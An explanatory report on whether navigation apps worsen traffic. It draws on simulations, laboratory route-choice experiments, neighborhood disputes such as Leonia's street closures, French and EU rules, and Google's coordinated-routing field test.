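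The traffic in Salt Lake City was also unusually light because of the pandemic. Arora and colleagues expect larger savings in heavier traffic. That is plausible for app users, who would have more congestion to avoid, but the results from Rome suggest that the effect on all drivers together depends on how many people use the app. The simulation may have underestimated the savings, because some of the original drivers were probably already using an app and the simulated app could not reroute anybody after departure.

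| Simulation | Routes of drivers without the app | What the app knows | Who is counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence, Milan and Rome | Fastest route, with large random errors | Typical traffic | All vehicles | Emissions often lowest at partial adoption in heavy traffic |
| Bay Area | Fastest route on empty roads | Live traffic during the trip | All vehicles | Delay lowest at full adoption |
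| Fremont | Calculated equilibrium | Live traffic during the trip | All vehicles | Traffic best at 30–60% |
| Salt Lake City | Routes from phone location records | Live traffic at departure | App users only | Users save 6.5% of their time |

The adoption rate at which apps begin to do harm therefore depends on the city, the hour, the service and how well the other drivers know the roads. Chan and colleagues found that their model matched real traffic best with 60 percent of drivers rerouting, which would put the Bay Area close to the point where further adoption brings little benefit. But their model does not include drivers who know the roads from experience, so some of that 60 percent may represent commuters who avoid jams without an app.

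### What simulations cannot show

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on today's trips in a city where no one uses navigation apps. Every result for zero adoption therefore depends on assumptions about how drivers would choose routes. The Bay Area and Italian simulations make nearly opposite assumptions, and both are reasonable simplifications.

A simulation can also give precise results but match real traffic poorly. In Salt Lake City, the typical error in simulated trip times was 17 percent outside rush hour and 25 percent during it, several times the reported saving. Some of this error cancels when researchers compare two runs of the same model, but not if the model misjudges how quickly alternative routes fill up. In the Bay Area, simulated car counts followed the real pattern well at most highway sensors, but simulated speeds did so less often.

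The models also leave out some of the ways people respond. Drivers in the Bay Area simulation accept every new route the app offers, and the number of trips is fixed, as in the standard theory. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) notes more generally that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and have a limited ability to reveal unexpected effects.

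Experiments on real roads also have problems. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that a control group is never fully separate, because what the treated group does affects it too. If an app sends half its users off a highway, the other half get a faster highway, and comparing the two groups would miss part of the effect. Cornacchia and colleagues add that a company can observe only its own users, that accidents and roadworks make every day different, and that a large test would need drivers' consent. They conclude that simulation is currently the feasible way to study the question at scale, although Google has since tested a form of coordinated routing in ten cities.

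## Laboratory experiments with people choosing routes

Laboratory experiments let researchers observe how people choose routes, which simulations have to assume. The experiments use a made-up network, where the researchers control the number of trips and the travel times.

In the standard design, about 18 students sit at separate computers. Each sees a map with a rule for what every road costs, and picks a route without talking to the others. The program then calculates each player's travel cost from the number of players on each road. Players start each round with a fixed sum and keep what remains after paying that cost, so a slow trip earns them less. The same group usually plays 40 or more rounds. Students in Mak, Gisches and Rapoport's *Route vs. Segment* (2014) earned an average of $20.90 for a session of about two hours.

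### People do take the harmful shortcut

*Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the Braess effect occurs when people choose routes. Its main network had the same shape as the one with 4,000 drivers. Everyone on a narrow road lost 10 points for each player on it, and everyone on a wide road lost 210 points regardless of traffic. Without the link, 18 players who split evenly lose 300 points each. When a link that deducts no points is added, all 18 use it at equilibrium and lose 360 each.

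Six groups of 18 people played 40 rounds with the link and 40 without. Three groups started with the link and three without, but the order made no difference to the results. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), which repeated the game with AI agents, gives the averages for the human players. Without the link, 9.02 players took one route and 8.98 the other. With it, 14.82 players used the link. That average includes the early rounds, and by round 40 every player in all six groups was using the link.

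The even split is weak evidence that the players had found an equilibrium, because they would also have split evenly on average by tossing coins. The result with the link is much stronger evidence, because random choice among three routes would put only six players on the link on average.

As in the example with 4,000 drivers, each person did better by using the link, whatever the others did. But the same people met in every round and could see how many had used the link, so they had plenty of chances to start avoiding it together.

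Later experiments reproduced the result with other participants and a larger network. Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game*, tested 144 students in Japan and described an earlier test in Hong Kong. Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, used a network with four routes, where adding two free links created two more routes.

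| Experiment | Groups | Cost per player at equilibrium, without and with the added links | Pay per round at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapoport and colleagues, United States | 6 groups of 18 | 300, 360 | 120, 60 |
| Hong Kong | 12 groups of 20 | 310, 400 | 180, 90 |
| Aoki and colleagues, Japan | 8 groups of 18 | 300, 360 | 100, 40 |
| Gisches and Rapoport, United States | 10 groups of 18 | 190, 240 | 100, 50 |

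In all four experiments, play moved toward the equilibrium with the added links, although a few of the Japanese players resisted this shift to the end. The large drops in pay partly reflect the fixed sum the researchers chose. In the first experiment, for example, players keep what is left of 420 points after travel costs, so a rise of only 20 percent in those costs halves their pay.

Aoki and colleagues also asked the 144 players which network they preferred. After 40 rounds without the link, 83 wanted to play with it. All 144 then played 40 rounds with the link, and each earned less than before. When asked again, only 10 still preferred the network with the link. Most players kept using the link even though they had learned that it hurt them. Average pay returned to its earlier level once the researchers removed the link.

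### When more information helped

Researchers have varied what players learn about traffic. Gisches and Rapoport told half of their groups how many players had used each road, and told players in the other half only about the roads they had taken. Both halves approached the bad equilibrium, so people can end up there without knowing the traffic on every road.

Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues (2002), in *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour*, gave groups of 18 a choice between a main road and a smaller side road. At equilibrium, 12 players take the main road and 6 take the side road. Some groups learned only their own travel time after each round, while others learned the times on both roads. In both cases, average traffic was very close to equilibrium, but traffic kept fluctuating from round to round until the end. Players who saw both times switched roads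 less often, which was an advantage because the players who switched most tended to earn least.

Mak and colleagues tested live information on a harder network, with eight overlapping routes. In five groups, players chose a whole route at the start. In the other five, players chose one road at a time and could see at each junction how many players had reached each point. These players reacted to the counts and changed routes between rounds somewhat less often, 24 times in 50 rounds rather than 28, but the traffic on the roads did not differ significantly between the two sets of groups.

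Total cost exceeded the equilibrium level by 13.4 percent without live information and by 11.3 percent with it. The equilibrium was only 1.5 percent worse than the system optimum, so most of the loss came from players' continual switching.

In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, Noussair and Qiao (2026) studied this kind of loss directly. Six players chose between two roads for 40 rounds. On the first road, each player's cost equaled the number of players on it, and on the second, it equaled twice the number of players on it. When four players take the first road and two take the second, each player's cost is 4. This split is both an equilibrium and the system optimum, so any loss must come from poor coordination.

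The researchers gave information about past traffic to none, half or all of the players. Players without it saw only their own earnings, which included a random amount, so they could not work out exactly how crowded the roads had been. Informing everyone made traffic worse in the early rounds, but in the long run, informing some or all players gave better results than informing none.

Simulations in the *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025) suggest why. When everyone is informed, too many players switch to the less crowded road at once, an instability that live traffic news can also cause. The swings are smaller when only half are informed, and they fade with experience. Players without information swing less, but too many tend to settle on the first road because they misjudge how they would have fared on the other.

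In the same simulations, information lost its value to each player as more players had it. The only player with information could save more than 1.5 points a round. If two others already had it, the saving was at most 0.02 points, and if three or more had it, there was none.

These experiments all used roads whose travel-time functions never changed, so the information was only about what other players did. A navigation app can also warn of an accident or a closed road. In some networks such warnings make the average trip slower, although they should be more useful. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* (Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues, 2017) tested such a network with 12 groups of 12 people. Information about road conditions during the trip raised total travel costs in 11 of the groups, although it also made costs less variable. *Pre-trip information and route-choice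 decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014) found that information before departure could raise costs on a network with two routes.

Both experiments tested for a loss that theory had already predicted. The result in eleven of the twelve groups is good evidence that people behave roughly as the theory says, but it is not an estimate of how often traffic information does harm in real cities.

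### Will people take a slower route to help others?

When everyone in the Braess game uses the link, a player who goes back to an old route loses 390 points instead of 360 but saves each of the 17 others 10 points. The group gains 140 points overall, but almost nobody did this for long. However, nobody had asked the players to switch back, and a routing app could show drivers such a request.

Researchers in Enschede, in the Netherlands, tested whether people would take a slower route when asked. They first had 211 people imagine a 28-minute commute and a phone message from the road authority suggesting a slower route to reduce congestion, improve safety or lower emissions. Most versions of the message gave the extra travel time, either 3 or 7 minutes. People chose the slower route in 46 percent of cases.

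The researchers then sent real advice to 28 commuters for five weeks in early 2017. To relieve congestion, they recommended on two working days a week a detour that added about 2 to 7 minutes. On the other days, they recommended the commuter's usual route.

| Advice that day | Took the usual route | Took the detour | Took another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route (153 trips) | 88% | 3% | 8% |
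| Detour (116 trips) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The 88 percent figure is a poor measure of obedience, because most of these commuters would have taken their usual route anyway. The share taking the detour is a better measure of the advice's effect, and it rose from 3 percent to 31 percent. That was still well below the 57 percent compliance in the most similar hypothetical choices, where people said what they would do given the same two kinds of message and the same goal.

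When commuters ignored the detour advice, the app asked them why. Only 3 of the 13 who answered said the detour took too much extra time. Others thought their choice would make no difference, the detour was busy, or their usual route was clear. Nobody chose the answer that they did not want to help, though people may be reluctant to admit that. The answers suggest that an app would have to convince drivers that the detour was useful as well as short.

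In the hypothetical choices, people complied less when the message only named a route than when it explained the purpose of the detour, showed how many others took it, or listed it first and stressed its advantages. In real trips, the researchers compared only the explanation with the message that named a route. They found no clear difference, but the sample of 28 people was too small to rule one out.

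*Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum* (Mariotte and colleagues, 2021) also used hypothetical choices, based on a real road network. When the goal was to reduce congestion, an explicit message advising the slower route worked better than information alone. Compliance fell as the extra travel time grew, and Vosough and Roncoli (2024) list eight studies that found the same.

Rewards have a less certain effect. Djavadian and colleagues offered points as well as information in a 2014 laboratory study, and compliance was only 21 to 28 percent. That was no better than the result in Enschede without rewards, but the two studies differ too much to show that rewards are useless. Charging for the crowded road can work very well. In a laboratory experiment with a short road that congests and a longer one that does not, the toll recommended by theory brought players very close to the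 most efficient split.

Even 31 percent compliance could be valuable, since diverting that share of drivers on Pigou's roads achieves most of the possible time saving. But each diverted driver there gives up almost 19 minutes, far more than anyone gave up in Enschede. If so few drivers complied that each gave up only 7 minutes, the group would get about 41 percent of the possible saving.

### From eighteen players to a city

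The 18 players in a Braess experiment make the same number of trips with and without the link, so changes in demand can't distort the result as they can after a real road closure. This makes the experiments the best evidence that people acting in their own interest will produce a Braess effect. They can't show how common networks with this effect are, because the researchers chose the costs and the number of players.

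Experiments with small groups probably exaggerate the harm from random switching. If 18 players each toss a coin to choose between two roads, the number on one road typically differs from nine by about two, or 12 percent of the group. With 18,000 drivers, the typical difference is only 0.4 percent, because individual choices mostly cancel out. The losses that Mak and colleagues measured may therefore be proportionally smaller in a city. Swings caused by everyone reacting to the same news do not cancel out, however many drivers there are.

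Players also learn under unusually good conditions. They know how many others are on the network and what each road will cost, and they make the same trip dozens of times in an hour or two. Commuters face changing weather and demand, and may need months to get as much practice. An app could replace some of that experience, but many drivers follow the route on the screen, while most of these experiments gave people information and let them choose. The results also can't be used to predict how AI agents will behave, because agents reacted differently from people to the same warning in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*.

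Compliance in a real scheme could be higher or lower than in Enschede. The commuters there had volunteered for the experiment, most worked at the university, and 79 percent scored as cooperative on a personality test, so they were probably more willing to help than the average driver. But 28 people were too few to noticeably reduce the city's traffic, so they never saw any benefit from their detours. In a large scheme, drivers would also gain from other people's detours, which might encourage them to take their turn.

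## Neighborhood disputes over rerouted traffic

Everyone in the laboratory experiments was a driver, but many of the people who object to navigation apps are residents who hear the traffic from home or have to wait for a gap in it to leave their driveways.

Heavier traffic on neighborhood streets can have several causes, though news reports tend to blame the apps for all of it. An app may correctly identify a side street as faster but send too many drivers down it, or it may send them there because its map is wrong. Traffic may also be growing for reasons unrelated to apps, such as new jobs or a popular beach. Only the first cause is a case of individually helpful assistance doing collective harm, and it is the hardest to prove.

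### Leonia closes sixty streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is a small borough a mile or two from the George Washington Bridge, which more than 140,000 vehicles cross each day, according to the Butler Eagle. Drivers avoiding the queues cut through its narrow, hilly streets, and some residents could not get out of their driveways (Rojc, 2018, *Flooded With Navigation App Users, a Town Closes Its Streets*). In January 2018, the borough closed 60 streets to outsiders with no business there. The closures applied every day from 6 to 10 a.m. and from 4 to 9 p.m. (Olohan, *Leonia road closures called 'legally invalid'*). Violators faced a $200 fine or up to 15 days in jail.

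Leonia officials blamed the apps. In WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), police chief Tom Rowe said that Waze and similar apps had steered thousands of cars a day into a town with only 18 officers. Mayor Judah Zeigler cited 8,000 extra vehicles in CBS News' *N.J. Towns Ordered To End Ban On Out-Of-Town Drivers*. These are the officials' own figures, and a count of cars on a street does not show which ones an app sent there. WNYC also reported that Leonia had been a popular detour for decades.

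The plan depended on the apps. Rowe told the New York Times that the aim was to work with them and "put these streets out of play," according to Courthouse News. Waze then showed the streets as off-limits to outsiders, and residents told CBS News that their streets were emptier and safer. The borough's attorney later told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced the ordinance. If so, the improvement came from warning signs and altered maps, which suggests that apps had been bringing in at least some of the traffic. But the signs would also deter drivers without apps, and residents' impressions are weak evidence of how much traffic fell.

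The closures also caused problems inside Leonia. *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018) mentions small businesses that lost customers, residents who had trouble hosting visitors, and parents who complained about being stopped on the school run. The parents' complaints make it more likely that the attorney meant only that nobody had paid a fine. WNYC reported that by February the borough was rewording its signs to reassure customers.

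### Four years of rulings

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove home to nearby Edgewater through Leonia, sued the borough that same January, and the state's transportation department later joined the case. New Jersey law requires the state's approval for any local traffic rule that affects a state road. Leonia had closed streets all along one side of Grand Avenue, a state road, without that approval. A judge therefore struck down the closures on August 30, 2018, and told the borough to take down its signs and notify Waze and other apps, as CBS News reported.

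In September, Leonia passed revised closures covering about 55 streets and asked the judge to suspend the August ruling while it sought approval. Judge Bariso refused in *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (2018). The state's transportation commissioner then rejected the revised closures, saying that towns have no power to create "no through" streets. On appeal, the Superior Court of New Jersey ruled in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020) that the commissioner had to examine the borough's evidence before deciding. The commissioner did so and rejected the closures again. The court upheld that decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022).

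The commissioner found that Leonia still relied on a 1998 report, written long before navigation apps. The state had made its own traffic counts, and the commissioner concluded that the rush-hour patterns did not come from drivers leaving the highways to reach the bridge on local streets. Press reports had treated the apps' role as settled. The Associated Press' *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*, for example, referred to problems "caused by navigation apps."

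The state's finding is the most direct evidence on the cause, and it goes against the borough. But the finding is narrow, because an app could also be guiding drivers like Rosa, who cut through Leonia to reach another New Jersey town rather than the bridge. The 2022 ruling also gives neither the counts nor their dates, so it is unclear whether they describe the traffic that Leonia complained about in 2017. Apps probably added some cars to an old shortcut, but nobody has shown how many.

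The same caution applies to accidents. The Butler Eagle's account of Leonia's traffic includes the 2014 death of a woman hit by a school bus on a day when trouble at the bridge had backed up traffic. Her death shows that congestion can be dangerous, but the account does not connect it to an app.

### Los Angeles: a blocked street and a steep one

Residents of Sherman Oaks, a Los Angeles neighborhood, have complained about Waze since about 2015. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 226*, which collects news reports on the dispute, describes a council member calling the app a threat to public safety. In 2017, the city planned to block one street during rush hour each day to stop the shortcut traffic. The plan shocked two of the street's residents, Thomas and Diane Vicari, who regularly drove downhill to take their grandchildren to school. The following year, the city council considered a wider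 proposal to curb app traffic on small streets.

The database's editors call the harm "alleged," which seems right, because people who know the hills will avoid a jammed freeway with or without an app. An automatic classifier labeled the incident "lack of capability or robustness." That category fits the reports of unsafe directions but not the main complaint, because an app that finds a real shortcut through Sherman Oaks is working as its designers intended.

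Baxter Street, elsewhere in Los Angeles, is one of the city's steepest. In *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes* (2018), Segarra reported that residents blamed Google Maps and Waze for more traffic and more crashes. Cars lost traction on the hill, and drivers could not see over the top. According to Robbie Adams, a resident, Waze refused to remove the street from its shortcuts, saying this would mean "changing the algorithm of the app in a weird way." The city later made part of the street one-way.

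The hill is a plausible cause of the crashes, and drivers unfamiliar with it are more likely to have trouble. It is less certain that apps sent those drivers there, since the evidence is what residents saw. If apps did, the fastest route could still have been a poor choice for the driver, because travel time does not account for a small risk of a crash.

### Fremont, Takoma Park and Southern Shores

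In Fremont, California, commuters avoiding Interstate 680 cut through residential streets, and the city banned some turns during commuting hours. Residents of Los Altos Hills, beside Interstate 280, complained of similar traffic. Strong job growth in the San Francisco Bay Area during the 2010s put more cars on both freeways and gave drivers more reason to leave them. Navigation apps spread during the same years, so a rise in side-street traffic over that period is not enough to tell whether job growth or the apps caused it.

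Timothy Connor, a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, told the Washington Post in 2016 that traffic on his street had suddenly jumped by several hundred cars an hour, and that he could hear Waze's directions through open car windows. To divert the traffic, he reported nonexistent wrecks and speed traps for about two weeks, until Waze blocked him. The overheard directions are better evidence than most of these disputes offer because they connect particular cars to an app, but they don't show how many of the drivers would have come anyway.

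False reports can also fail as a remedy because other users can contradict them. Google Maps prompts users to confirm a reported hazard, and a report that nobody confirms normally expires, as McNeal (2026) explains in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*. A resident would therefore have to keep inventing accidents. Drivers who believed the false reports would also lose time, and some would end up on another residential street.

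Tourists and a single road north account for most of the traffic in Southern Shores, on North Carolina's Outer Banks. On summer weekends, visitors drive through the town to rented houses in Duck and Corolla, and when the road backs up, drivers try the residential streets alongside it. In the summer of 2020, the town tested a weekend ban on left turns from the main highway onto one of these streets, South Dogwood Trail. Apps can show the side streets to first-time visitors, but without apps the visitors would still come, and their cars would still have to merge onto the same road north.

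### When the map is wrong

In September 2026, Google Maps showed the A9, a trunk road through Perthshire in Scotland, as closed when it was open. The app sent drivers onto a single-lane road near the villages of Guay, Tulliemet and Ballinluig, and two-way traffic quickly overwhelmed it. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reports that some drivers had to reverse out and others sped past people's homes. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that some residents could not leave home and that the disruption lasted a whole weekend. Google said it had fixed the problem, but users still reported traffic trouble days later.

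The false report that the A9 was closed is much stronger evidence of cause than anything from Leonia, because the road was open and drivers had little other reason to leave it. But the harm differs from the kind in Pigou's example, because the advice was bad for both the villagers and the drivers who followed it. A better map would have helped both groups.

A single app gave the wrong advice to many people at once, as it does with correct advice, so the error disturbed residents in a way that one driver with an outdated paper map would not have.

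A false closure can also do more damage than a real shortcut. An app stops diverting cars around a slow highway once the side road is just as slow. But it gives a closed road such a high weight that no jam on the single-lane road could make the A9 look faster. This would explain why Google Maps kept recommending the detour.

Other errors have had similar effects. deCourville mentions that in June 2025 Google Maps wrongly showed several German highways as closed during a busy holiday period. In October 2026, incident reports on Google Maps stopped expiring in places such as Chicago, and some stayed on the map for days. McNeal describes confusion among users but no streets overwhelmed by traffic, perhaps because a reported object on the road, unlike a closure, does not rule out a route.

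A wrong map can cause trouble even when traffic is light. Fortune (2024) reported that Apple Maps and Google Maps had not picked up changes to Greenside Lane in Edinburgh and kept directing drivers down it. Cars became stuck on a flight of steps. The directions were wrong for every driver, regardless of how many others followed them.

The case of Lullington, a village in Somerset, England, is harder to classify. Residents say that large numbers of lorries began driving through in July 2025, after Google Maps started suggesting the village as the shortest way to the town of Frome. Protothema's *Google Maps error flooded a small British village with lorries* (2025) describes damage to bridges, stone walls and historic houses along a single-lane road. The road exists and may be the shortest route, so the error was sending lorries down a road that suits only smaller vehicles.

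The app was plausibly responsible because the traffic changed in July, and growth caused by the economy rarely starts in a particular month. Still, many of the lorries were going to a nearby cheese factory, so a rise in deliveries could also explain part of the increase. Records of the factory's deliveries before and after July would help to show how much of the increase came from each.

Where an app's advice is correct, the evidence that it increased traffic on a street would be traffic counts from before and after the app began recommending that street, and counts from nearby streets it did not recommend. If traffic rose on all of them, the app would be a poor explanation. Companies know when they change a recommendation and which users follow it, but towns usually have only the counts, and often start counting after people complain.

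### Costs that travel time leaves out

Judge Bariso refused to suspend the ruling against Leonia partly because, the judge wrote, traffic did "no tangible harm" to residents, who at most had to leave for work or school a few minutes earlier. Leonia had argued only that it needed time to correct its procedures, so the judge did not have a full case about harm. But the judge considered only the time residents lost as drivers, while the borough was also concerned about safety and how fast police, fire crews and ambulances could respond.

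Total travel time also leaves out the effects on residents who aren't driving, since it counts only people in vehicles. It might count a resident who can't leave the driveway as a delayed driver, if the model includes driveways, but it doesn't count someone who keeps children indoors because of speeding cars or wakes up to engine noise.

Suppose an app sends 300 cars an hour down a street with 40 homes, and each driver saves 2 minutes. Total travel time falls by 600 minutes for every hour the diversion lasts. If an hour of the noise and danger is as bad for each household as losing 15 minutes, the harm equals the whole saving. If it is worse, the diversion does more harm than good, even though total travel time falls. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and different households would give very different figures, but leaving residents out of the calculation means treating the harm to them as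 zero.

Making apps count the delay to other drivers would not necessarily help the residents. In the earlier example, the freeway takes 23 minutes and the back road takes 25, so an ordinary app keeps its user on the freeway. An app that also counts the 12 minutes of delay the user would cause other drivers by taking the freeway puts that route at 35 minutes and recommends the back road. If people live along the back road, this app would send more traffic past their homes than the ordinary one.

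Planners can correct this by adding a penalty for each residential street, for example as part of a toll or as extra minutes in the app's calculation. The penalty would have to depend on the street as well as the number of cars, because one more car at night does more harm outside a bedroom window than beside a warehouse. Someone must also decide how many minutes of drivers' time a quieter street is worth, and residents and commuters will probably disagree.

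Concentrating traffic on a few main roads spares many streets but does not remove the conflict either, because people also live along those roads, often in cheaper housing. Brazeal's and Olohan's reports on Leonia describe how keeping its side streets quiet hurt shopkeepers and neighboring towns. Other residents of the region who lived on the main roads had no organized group representing them in the dispute.

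### What a town can do

A town usually cannot change how an app chooses routes, but it can change the roads. Closing a street or banning a turn removes some routes, and lowering a speed limit makes others slower. The app responds only after its map includes the change or it detects slower traffic.

| Remedy | Effect on the app's calculation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Closing streets to outsiders | Removes them for through trips | Keeps out customers and visitors, and may be illegal |
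| Turn ban or one-way street | Removes one way into or along the street | Residents must take detours too |
| Speed limit, speed bumps or stop signs | Adds seconds to the trip | Too little to offset a large saving |
| Warning signs alone | None until the map includes the rule | Drivers may ignore them |
| Request to the company | Depends on what the company agrees to | The company can refuse |

A lower speed limit keeps routing apps from sending drivers down a street only if the shortcut saves little time. A half-mile street takes 72 seconds at 25 miles per hour and 2 minutes at 15, so the lower limit adds 48 seconds. That won't divert traffic if the street saves drivers ten minutes in a freeway jam. The cars that still come should at least be going more slowly, which makes the street safer even if it is no quieter.

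Rosa suggested four-way stops, one-way streets and speed bumps as less severe alternatives for Leonia, according to The Press Group's *Street fight moves back to court room*. These measures apply to everyone, so no one has to decide who counts as an outsider, but they also slow residents and ambulances. Leonia rejected separate proposals from the transportation department.

Any of these remedies can move traffic to neighboring areas. A month after Leonia closed its streets, dozens of people from neighboring Englewood lined up at a council meeting to complain to Mayor Zeigler. Olohan reports, however, that Fort Lee seemed pleased with lighter traffic on its streets, and that Teaneck and Palisades Park had no objections. The overall effect on the region is therefore unclear, and a survey of Leonia's residents alone would not have measured it.

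Weehawken, another town near the Hudson River, had a ban on outside traffic similar to Leonia's. The state argued in court that it could expect traffic problems if towns everywhere could pass such rules. Each town would have good reason to close its own side streets, but if all of them did, every trip, including those by their own residents, would have to use the main roads. This is the same problem as with the apps, except that here towns make the self-interested choices. The state's power to review closures is one way to make towns consider each other, but it also let the state block Leonia's ban without offering residents any relief.

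Asking a company to remove a street from its routes is the cheapest and least certain remedy. Google's form for reporting a wrong step in a set of directions suits the people of Perthshire, who complained that the app had made a mistake. Someone on Baxter Street would have to explain that the directions were correct and that Google should change them anyway. If the company agreed, the traffic would move to another street, and the company would have to decide what to tell the residents there.

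### Laws on navigation services

The Leonia rulings placed duties on the borough but not on the app companies. European law addresses the companies more directly, though much of it concerns data.

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2022/670 requires road authorities and others who hold certain traffic data, including closures and speed limits, to make them available in a standard digital form. France has drafted a national measure with a similar purpose, the Ministère de l’aménagement du territoire et de la décentralisation's *Décret relatif à la numérisation des données et informations de circulation*. It would require traffic authorities, road managers and parking operators to supply their information digitally, even if they first have to convert it from another form.

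Better data could prevent some mistakes like those that sent cars onto steps and lorries into villages, if the companies use it. It would not have prevented the error on the A9 unless Google's software had checked the supposed closure against the official record. It also doesn't help where an app's advice is already correct, because accurate information about every side street makes it easier to find the ones that save time.

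Another French rule does address how many people follow the advice. Article L. 1115-8-1 of the transport code forbids digital travel services from favoring the mass use of secondary roads to relieve roads meant for heavy traffic. A government answer published by the Assemblée nationale lists this among the services' obligations. The services must also show restrictions in low-emission zones, rank suggested routes by environmental impact and take account of all restrictions on heavy vehicles. A decree of August 2022 sets out how the obligations apply and gives local traffic authorities a role.

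The duty on heavy vehicles would suit a village like Lullington if the road there had a weight or width limit for an app to follow. The ban on mass use of secondary roads is more unusual, because sending one driver down a country lane is harmless and an app breaks the ban only by giving many drivers the same advice.

The rule therefore fits the problem well but is hard to enforce. An authority can count the cars on a lane, but it needs the companies' records to find out how many were following an app, and it must decide how many count as mass use. If four apps each send 100 cars an hour down a lane, the lane carries 400, but each company can say its own share was modest.

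## Field tests in working cities: coordinated routing and congestion charging

Towns have to work around the routes that navigation apps recommend, but the companies that run the apps can change those routes. Google did so in ten American cities, in an experiment published in *Nature Cities* in June 2026. By Google's account, it was the first large real-world test of using a navigation app to improve traffic. Since January 2025, New York has been trying an older remedy, charging drivers to enter the most crowded part of Manhattan.

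### A hidden penalty on congested roads

In each city, the researchers chose roughly 100 road segments with a history of bottlenecks or heavy rush-hour traffic. According to Arora and Kreidieh, the researchers then added a penalty to these segments in the app's route calculation. The app still recommended the route with the best total score after the penalty, so the recommendation changed only where another route was nearly as fast.

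Suppose a highway takes 20 minutes, a parallel road takes 21, and the app adds a 2-minute penalty to the highway. The app counts the highway as 22 minutes and recommends the parallel road. If that road took 25 minutes, the app would still recommend the highway. The penalty therefore also limits detours, because the app adds at most 2 minutes to a user's trip to avoid the highway. Google's version also preferred alternatives on similar types of road, which should have kept it from replacing a highway with a residential street.

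The test ran for six months and changed the recommended route for under 2 percent of trips. The ten cities included Los Angeles, San Francisco, Seattle, Salt Lake City, Chicago and Atlanta, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026).

### Why whole cities switched together

Companies usually test a change by giving it to a random share of users and comparing them with the rest (an A/B test). But on a crowded road, the two groups affect each other, as Pappalardo and colleagues warned.

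Pigou's two roads show how badly such a test can mislead. Suppose everyone starts on the second road, and a modified app sends one in five of its users to the first, which always takes an hour. If all drivers had the modified app, the average trip would fall from 60 minutes to 50.4. If only half of them get it, a tenth of the traffic leaves the second road, and the trip along it falls from 60 minutes to 54. Drivers without the modified app then average 54 minutes, while its users average 55.2 because some of them take the slow road. The test therefore seems to show that the modified app makes its users' trips 1.2 minutes longer.

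Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, define two quantities that are easily confused in such a test. Let T(p) be the average result for people with the new version when a share p of people have it, and C(p) the average for everyone else. An A/B test measures T(p) − C(p), but the effect of changing everyone's version is T(1) − C(0). In the example, the first is a loss of 1.2 minutes and the second is a saving of 9.6 minutes.

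Spang and colleagues ran into this problem at Netflix. During the COVID-19 pandemic, streaming services lowered their video quality to reduce the load on the internet, and congestion fell on some networks. But when they tested the measure on a random share of the traffic, that share got 5 percent less data through and had 5 percent longer delays, because the rest of the traffic took up the capacity this freed.

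A test can also be wrong in the opposite direction, showing a benefit that disappears once everyone adopts the change. In a laboratory test, ten applications shared one link, and those that opened two connections got data twice as fast as those that opened one. When all ten opened two, each was only as fast as when all had opened one, and they had to resend more lost data. At any stage of adoption, an A/B test would have shown an advantage for opening the second connection. A comparison of drivers with and without a navigation app can mislead in the same way.

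Google avoided the problem with a *switchback* design, alternating treatment days with control days and comparing the two. Everyone in a city who asked for directions got the modified routing on treatment days and the usual routing on control days. When Spang and colleagues simulated such a design with their Netflix data, it removed much of the bias.

Traffic varies from day to day, so small effects take many days to detect. Google's researchers also used a statistical model that combines information from different cities and hours. This makes the average more precise, but it tends to pull the estimate for an unusual city toward the others.

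### Thirteen seconds in half an hour

| Measure | Result on treatment days |
|---|---|
| Speed on targeted segments | About 2% higher |
| Fuel consumption rate on targeted segments | 0.5–1.0% lower |
| Speed on all affected segments | About 0.35% higher |
| Speed on all affected segments in the morning and afternoon peaks | 0.5% higher |

The affected segments include the roads that received the diverted traffic. SFGate also reported that travel times fell by 0.7 percent, or about 13 seconds in a half-hour trip. Speeds rose most, by about 4.6 percent, where the researchers targeted highways, as in Los Angeles. Michael Manville, an urban planning professor at UCLA who did not take part, called the result "not gigantic but noticeable."

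Çolak and colleagues estimated that perfect coordination would shorten the average rush-hour trip by about 5 percent in Boston and 8 percent in the San Francisco Bay Area. If the 0.7 percent is comparable to these estimates, Google achieved roughly a tenth of the estimated gain by changing very few routes.

The environmental benefit is small and less certain. Arora and Kreidieh mention potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide per city per year. SFGate gives about 1,000 metric tons a year, which it compares to the emissions of 200 vehicles.

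### The drivers and streets that took the extra traffic

Trips can take longer even when speeds rise, because a diverted driver may travel farther. Suppose 1,000 drivers each make a half-hour trip entirely on affected roads, and the app diverts 20 of them. A speed gain of 0.35 percent saves each of the other 980 drivers about 6 seconds, or 103 minutes in total. The diversions would increase total travel time if the 20 drivers lost more than about 5 minutes each. Google's routes had similar travel times, so the actual losses were probably well below that, but Arora and Kreidieh give no separate figure for the diverted drivers.

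In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to a larger number of road segments, mainly around the edge of the region. Arora and Kreidieh report that these roads stayed fast even though they carried more vehicles. That is good for drivers, but it is little evidence about noise or safety for the people living beside the roads. Spreading traffic thinly also makes any harm harder to notice than in a place like Leonia.

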